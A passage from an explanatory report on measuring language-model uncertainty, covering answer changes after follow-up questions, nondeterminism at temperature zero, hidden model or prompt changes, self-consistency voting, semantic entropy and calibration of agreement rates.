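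Confidence scores shifted after a follow-up even when answers did not. After the cautious re-ask, Qwen2.5-7B's verbalized confidence fell by 10 points on average, while the average probability of the tokens in its answer rose by 14. The fall in verbalized confidence was mostly specific to this model. After the user objected and gave a wrong answer, token probability was a much worse confidence score, with its AUROC dropping from 0.85 to 0.63.

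### Repair with retrieved evidence

A user who doubts an answer seldom knows the right one, so Tran tested whether a search could supply it. Tran used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, to pick one sentence from documents about each question, then presented it to the model in the next message as a retrieved note.

The top-ranked sentence fixed only 22% to 27% of persistent errors, depending on the model. Across the four models, it fixed 90 of 111 errors when it contained the right answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't. When Tran deliberately chose the best-ranked sentence containing the right answer, it fixed 67% to 76% of errors, while the best-ranked sentence without it fixed 2% to 12%.

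Adding relevant-looking sentences that didn't contain the answer also lowered accuracy. On questions the models had been getting right, accuracy fell from 100% to 78% for two models, 65% for another and 30% for the fourth.

Tran suggests checking that the evidence contains the answer before using it to correct a model. A filter that used the known right answer reduced the damage on trivia questions and kept most of the corrections, but a real system doesn't have that answer. A filter that looked for the model's own answer instead fixed only 2% to 12% of errors. The experiment shows that these models needed new content to correct themselves, and that asking again without it rarely helped.

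### Keeping one's own answer and overreacting to criticism

Models that keep their answer when a question is repeated can still change it when someone objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two opposing tendencies. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The prompt also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy. The advice could agree, disagree or be blank. The researchers invented the adviser, so they controlled both its answers and its accuracy.

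The model changed 32.5% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer, although it had no new evidence for that answer. Merely seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 points.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with the Bayesian rule and found that, when its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice had nearly the correct effect. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The odds should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4 × 0.3/0.7), or 63% confidence, so the model should keep its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave it about 37% confident, and it would switch.

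A model can tend to keep an answer it can see and also overreact to criticism of that answer. Opposing advice changed 85% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. This helps explain why a neutral repeat and an objection can have such different effects in the same conversation. The first answer is visible in both cases, but only the objection triggers the overreaction to criticism.

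Kumaran and colleagues attribute the stickiness to a drive for self-consistency, because it disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from another model. A later experiment complicates that explanation. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) showed Qwen3.5-27B a full worked solution before giving it wrong advice. The solution cut the effect of a bare wrong suggestion on right answers by about 22 points, whether Ni presented it as the model's own or as another participant's. Kumaran and colleagues used a different model and showed it only a chosen option, with no reasoning. A worked argument may influence a model whoever wrote it, while a bare choice may do so only if it is the model's own, but neither experiment tests this directly.

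Keeping the earlier solution visible also preserves mistakes. When given a note containing only the right answer, Qwen3.5-27B corrected 80% of its errors if the earlier solution was absent and 23% if it was visible. Without any advice, it corrected 21% and 9% respectively. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore better off leaving the first answer out of the conversation.

### What a changed answer can measure

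A change of answer partly reflects uncertainty. Huang and Zhang sampled each model 21 times on every moral story, then applied pressure. An opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on stories where the samples had been split than on those where they had all agreed. But stories with full agreement were far more common, and they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. A user therefore can't tell from a changed answer whether one of those models was uncertain beforehand.

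An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret. In the latitude experiment, when the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often the more confident it had been. The relationship was almost linear, so the rate of change was a good indicator of the model's uncertainty. When the first answer was visible, the model never changed it at any level of confidence, so the repeated answers no longer showed how uncertain it had been. Psychologists who retest people have to guard against a similar carryover from the first test.

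In Vo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's answers varied more when the conversation history was visible to it. Conversation history can hide variation or create it, so no fixed correction would turn a flip rate into a measure of uncertainty.

Flip rates are also a poor measure of susceptibility to pressure, because some answers would have changed anyway. On some of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers even with the user's objection deleted. Measuring the effect of pressure requires subtracting that baseline, which an ordinary user who types "Are you sure?" can't do. Measuring uncertainty requires asking the question in a new session, where the model's earlier answer and the user's doubt can't affect the response.

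## Why fresh runs of the same question give different answers

Some of the variation in answers between fresh runs comes from the model's own probabilities, which a confidence signal should measure. The rest comes from rounding in the hardware or from changes to the input that the user cannot see.

### The random draw

At temperatures above zero, each sample is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so disagreement between samples does reflect the model's doubt.

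The draw uses a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting the seed controls this kind of randomness. Reusing a seed helps developers reproduce a result, but it invalidates a stability test because five runs with the same seed will normally return the same answer, even if the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.4.

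Much of the variation from random sampling is in wording. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of the tokens in a model's written reasoning have high uncertainty, and many of those don't affect the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a token that could be "company" or "company's". According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-uncertainty tokens help to plan the solution. A stability test should therefore compare only the final answers.

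### Early words that change the answer

A few tokens change the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for them in GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They took one response, swapped in other likely tokens at each position, let the model finish the text many times and counted the final answers. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most common until the 34th token, after which nearly all the continuations wrongly answered Mia Sara.

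They illustrate this with the question of who the British head of state is. A model that starts with "The current year is 2021" will go on to name Queen Elizabeth, and one that starts with 2024 will name King Charles. If the model writes 2021 in 30% of runs and 2024 in 70%, it will name the Queen in about 30% of runs, even though it is almost certain of the name by the end of each run. Its uncertainty is therefore visible across fresh runs but not in the token probabilities at the end of a single run.

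Sampling too few continuations can make forks look more common than they are. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two small open models, using 200 continuations for each likely token. With few continuations, the mix of answers seemed to shift at almost every word, but with hundreds it stayed nearly flat apart from a few sharp jumps. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

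*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that the most common forking tokens in competition maths are signs, operators, digits and variable names. A model that gives both a plus and a minus substantial probability is uncertain about that step, and also about the answer if the two signs lead to different results. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues also found forks at spaces and at the choice between "that" and "who". These are harder to interpret because it is not obvious what the model would be uncertain about.

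### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

Identical requests often give different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

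A language model adds up a great many numbers for every token, and the order of addition can vary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this variation to the timing of the many parallel threads on a graphics chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, quotes that explanation and argues that it is incomplete. The company's researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

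They traced the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and it splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference wasn't a factual disagreement.

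The lab then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead, LLM-42, which keeps the fast routines but checks the output and redoes part of it where necessary.

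At temperature zero, batch invariance would give every question an agreement rate of 1.0, including those the model gets wrong, so it doesn't make repeated answers more informative about the model's uncertainty.

### Rounding errors and near ties

Rounding changes a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on a small Qwen model. As a control, they ran each text twice on its own and found no differences. Running each text in a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). At all 62, the original top token had been at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up.

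These rare flips add up over a long answer. In the same study, 53.8% of solutions to school maths problems differed in at least one token between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32, before the researchers trained the model to reduce these differences.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, all at temperature zero. With the common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one reasoning model's responses on a set of maths problems diverged at some point, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 percentage point (standard deviation). On a harder set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy varied by 9 points, or about three problems. A 32-bit format cut the share of diverging responses on the first set to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time.

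At temperature zero, noise in the computing system can change an answer only where the model gives two tokens nearly equal probabilities. Repeated runs at this setting are therefore a poor way to measure a model's uncertainty. A model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two one-token answers would give the same one every time, while a model that assigns 50.1% and 49.9% might switch between them depending on server load.

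*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also matters at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore this will overestimate a model's own uncertainty. With ordinary sampling, though, the random draw usually causes much more variation than rounding does.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

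Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters to users in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. They counted the questions on which all ten runs gave the same answer, and those on which all ten gave exactly the same text. Both counts are stricter than the agreement rate, since a single differing run excludes a question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples.

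| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Navigation | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| Humorous edits of names | 95.2% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 74.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 63.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
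| College maths | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |

On college maths, GPT-4o got 88% of the questions right in at least one of ten runs but only 44% in all ten. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, got 75% right at least once and 3% every time. Across all the models and tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs.

Agreement was lower when the models wrote longer responses, which fits the idea that each extra token is another chance for a near tie. Atil and colleagues could not see inside the providers' servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. The models they tested are now old, but newer models can show the same effect because the batching that Thinking Machines Lab identified is a feature of the servers.

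### Questions that only seem identical

The model behind a name can change between runs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a hosted model. They recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token and detected 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so the chance that a test includes one is about 0.2% if it takes a day and about 7% if it is spread over a month.

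A later study by the same group, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found changes more often. It followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes `chat-latest` as pointing to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and the company updated the alias on June 24, 2026. Developers can avoid such changes by requesting a dated version. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's example of choosing `gpt-4-0314` over the generic `gpt-4`.

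Requests can also reach different models or servers on the same day. A provider may send easy questions to a cheaper model, or move some users to a new version before others. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite routing faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. When answers differ because one server is faulty, the difference doesn't measure how sure the model is.

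Answers can also differ because the model receives different text. Most chat products add a system prompt, which is hidden instructions placed before the user's question. OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant on January 22, 2026, to make the model more conversational, but kept the model's name, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Account memory can insert notes from earlier chats, so a new session may still include parts of the last answer. Users also change the input, knowingly, when they reword the question or reorder its options.

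When a model uses web search, two runs may retrieve different pages and give different answers because the pages disagree. This variation may reveal real doubt about the facts, but it depends on the sources and the search engine as well as the model.

If a provider or a developer's own software caches a reply and returns it whenever the same request arrives, every repeat will match and the agreement rate will be 1.0. Many providers also cache their processing of the prompt, but the model still generates a new answer each time.

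### A protocol and a noise floor

Someone who wants repeated answers to reflect the model's doubt can hold most of these conditions fixed:

1. Use the developer interface and request a dated model version. In a chat app, turn off memory and use temporary chats.
2. Send exactly the same text every time, including the system prompt, and turn off web search and other tools.
3. Use the same temperature and reasoning settings throughout, but do not fix the seed.
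4. Turn off any cache of replies. Long replies that match word for word at a normal temperature suggest that one is active.
5. Collect all the samples within a few hours, and alternate between questions so that a fault or an update doesn't fall on one question alone.
6. Extract the final answers and compare only those.

Researchers can estimate the remaining noise by mixing in control questions whose answers are not in doubt, such as "What is the capital of France?", in the same format as the real ones. The noise floor is the share of control samples that differ from the known answer. It includes errors from faulty servers, cut-off replies and mistakes in extracting the answer. If 20 control questions with 15 samples each produce no such differences, the true rate is probably below 1% (three divided by the 300 samples, a standard approximation for 95% confidence).

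Suppose instead that 2% of control samples are stray. One disagreeing answer among 20 samples on a real question is then weak evidence of doubt, because noise alone would produce at least one stray answer about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Three or more stray answers would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Easy control questions rarely involve near ties, so they miss most of the effect of rounding. Where the provider allows temperature zero, repeating the real questions at that setting shows how often their answers change for reasons other than random sampling.

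Another check, a permutation test, can reveal a change of model partway through. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used one, and it also works on final answers. Suppose 18 of 20 morning samples give 0 as the 50th digit of pi, but only 11 of 20 evening samples do. The test pools all 40 answers, shuffles them into two new groups of 20, and repeats the shuffle many times. A gap of seven or more appears in only about 3% of shuffles, which is reason to suspect that something changed between the sessions and to collect the samples again. With many questions, a few gaps that large will appear by chance, so the same test should be run on the control questions.

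## Turning repeated answers into a confidence score

Turning a set of fresh-context samples into a confidence score requires deciding which samples give the same answer and how likely an answer is to be correct at a given level of agreement.

### Sampling and voting

The usual procedure comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues were trying to make models better at reasoning problems. With small additions for free text, it runs as follows:

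1. Ask the question in several fresh sessions, with random sampling on, and let the model write out its reasoning.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and discard the rest.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Return the answer with the largest group.
5. Report that group's share as the agreement rate.

One of the paper's examples is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Across a set of school maths problems, choosing the most common answer from 40 samples raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

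Voting helps when a model's errors are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over many samples will almost always be right. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, because more samples make the vote converge on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right.

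Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions. Five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose with the agreement rate, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

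The extraction step can distort the score. If a response contains no recognizable final answer, a program may record an empty string, and a simple comparison then counts two empty strings as agreement. It is safer to treat each failed extraction as disagreeing with every other response and to report the number of failures.

### One set of samples, several scores

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the 50th decimal digit of pi, and it answers 0 seven times, 5 twice and 8 once.

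| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 7/10 − 2/10 | 0.50 |
| Number of distinct answers | 0, 5 and 8 | 3 |
| Entropy | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 nats |
| Chance that two of the samples match | (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) | 44/90, or 0.49 |

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and 0.80 nats equals 1.16 bits. The last row counts ordered pairs of different samples. Of the 90 pairs (10 × 9), 44 match, with 42 from the group of seven and 2 from the group of two.

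None of these numbers is more correct than the others. The agreement rate describes the most common answer, while the entropy and the matching chance describe the whole set. The difference matters to a user who sees one sample instead of the most common answer. A sample that gave 0 matches six of the other nine, while a sample that gave 5 matches only one. Averaging these shares over all ten samples gives 44/90 again, so the matching chance is how often, on average, another run gives the same answer as a randomly chosen sample.

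### Grouping free text by meaning

Sentences are harder to compare than digits because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over exact texts is still 0.94, although the model now answers Paris 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers first gives an entropy of 0.33, which is called semantic entropy because it is computed over meanings.

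Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, a test called mutual entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so these count as different answers. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other, so they count as the same answer. The word "Paris" on its own entails nothing, so the method attaches the question to each answer before comparing them.

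The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing group and adds it to the first group where the two answers entail each other. If there is no such group, the answer starts a new one. Ten samples need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions. A small language model trained to recognize entailment can do this with little compute.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to estimate the probability of each meaning. One adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled answers with that meaning. The other, used in discrete semantic entropy, takes the share of samples with that meaning. The discrete version needs only the text and performed about as well. The 0.80 nats in the table is the discrete semantic entropy of the pi samples.

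They computed entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 1, then judged the correctness of a separate response generated at 0.1. Low entropy is evidence for that response only if the response belongs to the dominant group, so a system built this way should check that it does.

Long answers need an extra step, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues broke 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions to get the claim's score.

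### Splits and merges

A grouping program can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that splits create false disagreement and lower the measured confidence, while merges create false agreement and raise it. If the program splits the seven matching answers in the pi example into groups of four and three, the agreement rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28 nats. If it instead merges the two 5s into the group of seven, the agreement rate rises to 0.90 and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

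Entailment models tend to make a language model's answers look less stable than they are, while sentence embeddings, which represent a text's overall content as a list of numbers, tend to make them look more stable. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested several of these tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. When one correct answer was short and the other much longer, entailment models rated their similarity at only 0.29 on average, although both stated the same fact. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, embeddings rated the similarity between the two versions at 0.91 on average.

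Extra detail can split samples into separate groups even when they all give the same answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes samples that correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added different invented details about it. The short answer didn't entail those details, so the program grouped the samples separately and the entropy was near its maximum. The paper's fix was to extract a short answer from each sample and group those. The resulting score measures confidence only in "Canberra", so it misses the errors in the invented details.

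Audits suggest that programs group short factual answers fairly accurately. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and found that their classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94%. Most of the errors there came from replies such as "I am not sure, but...", which the program put in separate groups although they all conveyed the same lack of information.

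Small error rates add up over a set of samples. Suppose a classifier wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs, and ten samples all give the same answer. The program compares the first sample with each of the other nine, so there is a 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, chance that at least one false split makes a perfectly stable question look slightly unstable.

In some cases, no general rule can decide whether two answers are the same, because that depends on what the asker needs. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the program counted these as different answers, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking. They also describe a question about which protein a cancer drug targets, where the right and wrong answers differ by a single letter. Anyone who reports an agreement rate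 for free text should therefore also say how they grouped the answers.

### How much a few samples can tell

An agreement rate is an estimate, and with few samples it is a rough one. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the share of n independent samples that give it has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Substituting the observed 0.70 for p, with ten samples, gives a standard error of 0.14. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.89.

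The formula breaks down when all the samples agree. It then gives a standard error of zero, as if five identical answers proved that the sixth would match. A better approach is to find the largest chance of a different answer that is still compatible with what happened. If each run differs from the observed answer with probability d, all n runs match with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

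d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples | Standard error at a true share of 0.70 | If all agree, highest chance that the next run differs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% |

These are limits, not best guesses. After five identical answers the true chance of a different one is probably well below 45%, but the samples can't rule that figure out. They also concern only what the model would answer next. Fifty identical answers could all be wrong. (Psychometricians have a related formula, named after Spearman and Brown, for how the reliability of a test grows with its length.)

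The agreement rate is also biased upward, because it always uses whichever answer happened to appear most often. If a model guesses evenly among four options, each has a true share of 0.25, but in five samples some option must appear at least twice, and the most frequent one accounts for about half the samples on average. An agreement rate of 0.4 or 0.6 from five samples can therefore come from pure guessing. The chance that two samples match doesn't have this bias, and averages 0.25 in the same case.

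Entropy from few samples errs in the same direction, since rare answers may not turn up at all. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't seen. Answers that appear only once suggest that others are still missing. With f₁ such answers among n samples, the estimated coverage is:

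c = 1 − f₁/n

In the pi example, one answer (8) appears once, so c is 0.9. The ecologists' estimator multiplies each share p by c and then gives more weight to rare answers, which a sample of this size could easily have missed:

corrected entropy = −Σ cp ln(cp) / (1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ)

This raises the entropy of the pi samples from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. McCabe and colleagues refined the coverage estimate further and tested it on five small open models, using 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, their version came closer to the reference entropy than the uncorrected formula did for every model and question set. It can overestimate the entropy when a very rare answer appears early, as it did on three questions with one model.

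### Stopping early

Drawing 20 or 50 samples for every question takes a lot of compute, and many questions don't need that many. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) traces work since 2023 on rules that stop sampling once the answers agree enough. The simplest rule, early-stopping self-consistency, stops when several samples in a row, typically four, give the same answer.

A more flexible rule, adaptive consistency, compares the vote counts of the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂. Let θ be the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either answer. If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before sampling, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution once the votes are counted. Sampling stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half reaches a threshold, usually 0.95.

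When all samples agree, the probability is 1 − (1/2)^(v₁ + 1). This is 0.94 after three samples and 0.97 after four, so sampling stops at four. With one dissenting answer, it stops at six against one. The pi samples, at seven against two, reach 0.945, just short of the threshold, so the rule would require an eleventh sample.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, argue that such rules waste samples by counting every response equally. Their method, ReASC, measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are in the least certain stretches of a response. If the first response scores above a threshold, the system accepts it and stops. Otherwise it keeps sampling, and each response adds this many votes to its answer:

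votes = max(1, exp(0.7z))

Here z is how many standard deviations the response's confidence is above the average. A response one standard deviation above average counts as two votes, so two such responses with the same answer satisfy a rule that would otherwise need four matching responses. A response with low confidence still counts as one vote.

The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with at most 16 samples per question. ReASC set its thresholds without labelled answers in these tests.

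| Method | School maths: accuracy | School maths: computation saved | Olympiad maths: accuracy | Olympiad maths: computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 samples | 92.1% | – | 29.9% | – |
| Stop after four identical answers | 92.0% | 60% | 30.0% | 24% |
| Beta rule | 92.1% | 63% | 30.2% | 27% |
| ReASC | 92.0% | 69% | 30.5% | 31% |

Stopping early accounts for most of the saving, and weighting the votes adds a few points. Savings are smaller on hard problems, where the samples keep disagreeing. For Gemma 3 4B on school maths, with a threshold set on 128 labelled questions, ReASC accepted 51% of first responses, and 98% of those were right. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B on harder problems, it accepted only 7%, and 86% of those were right. The method needs token probabilities, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may work less well if a model is systematically overconfident.

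Another way to save samples is to vary the method. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program, and can stop as soon as the two answers agree. A slip in mental arithmetic is unlikely to recur in code, so this agreement is better evidence than agreement between two solutions that use the same method. A misreading of the question could still affect both.

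All these rules are designed to find the winning answer with few samples, not to measure confidence. The Beta rule can stop after four identical samples, when the chance that the next run will differ could still be as high as 53%. A model that gives its most common answer only 80% of the time will often produce it four times in a row, and the system will then record an agreement rate of 1.0. ReASC often stops after one response, which gives no agreement rate. A developer who wants to limit sampling and still get a usable score could set a minimum number of samples, or at least record how many samples each score is based on.

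Stricter guarantees require far more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a stopping rule that limits the chance of misidentifying the model's most likely answer to 5%, regardless of the model's true answer distribution or how often one checks the running counts. Even if every sample agrees, the rule can't stop before the 53rd, so it never stops early with a budget of 20 samples.

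Some rules produce a number that looks like a probability of being right. *BARS* (2026) gives the formula for one called CGES, which multiplies the confidence scores of all the samples as if each sample were independent evidence. Suppose there are three candidate answers and every sample has a confidence of 0.6. Each vote then multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 0.6/0.2, or 3. In the pi samples, 0 leads 5 by five votes, so its calculated probability is 0.995. But drawing samples independently from one model's distribution doesn't make them independent evidence about pi.

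### One pair of answers per question

Measuring how agreement behaves across many questions doesn't require a precise agreement rate for each one. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) use this fact in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* to learn a confidence score from just two responses per question, without using correct answers.

The first response is the one to score. The second is a probe, and the only thing recorded is whether its answer matches (B = 1) or not (B = 0). Let S be the unknown chance that a new sample would match the first answer. A single B is a very noisy measure of S, but its average is exactly S. Now let U be any score available from the first response alone, such as its average token probability. Among questions with the same U:

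average of B = average of S

For example, suppose 100 questions have a token-probability score near 0.9, and the probe matches on 72 of them. The average chance of a match at that score is then about 0.72, with a standard error of 0.04, although the chance for any single question is still poorly known. When a new response scores 0.9, the system reports a confidence of 0.72 without drawing more samples.

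To avoid choosing bins by hand, Zollo and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose six questions, in order of increasing score, have matches of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The value falls from the second question to the third, so the method replaces both values with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. A real data set has hundreds of questions, so the steps are much finer.

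They tested the method on nine open reasoning models and five sets of maths and general questions, 36 combinations in all. For each combination, they used 400 questions to fit the score and 600 to test it. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) against correct answers.

| Confidence score | Extra responses per new question | ECE, maths | ECE, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.135 | 0.401 |
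| Token probability | 0 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Token probability, relabelled with binary agreement | 0 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| Share of 100 further samples that match | 100 | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| Score trained on correct answers | 0 | 0.038 | 0.064 |

Binary agreement cut the calibration error of token probabilities by more than half. But relabelling a score can't make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so Zollo and colleagues also trained a new score on the model's internal state. It ranked answers somewhat better, but still much worse than 100 samples did. A version for closed models, which uses a separate model to read the question and response, did nearly as well as the one that used internal states.

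A score trained on single pairs is better calibrated on general questions than the 100-sample rate, even though it only approximates that rate. One likely reason is that the score distinguishes less sharply between questions. It averages over some on which agreement is too high and others on which it is too low, so the errors partly cancel and ECE falls. In the earlier ten-question example, giving every answer the same confidence made the errors cancel completely.

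The method's mathematical guarantee covers only agreement between answers. As the number of questions grows, the reported confidence approaches the true average chance that answers match. As a measure of correctness, it can still be off by as much as the remaining gap between agreement and accuracy, which can't be measured from any amount of unlabelled data.

### From an agreement rate to a probability of being right

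Closing that gap requires questions with known answers. The simplest method is to run the whole procedure on those questions, group them by agreement rate, and count how many answers in each group are right. The data below are invented, with ten samples for each of 500 questions.

| Agreement rate | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 176 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 or 0.9 | 100 | 74 | 0.74 |
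| 0.6 or 0.7 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 or lower | 100 | 31 | 0.31 |

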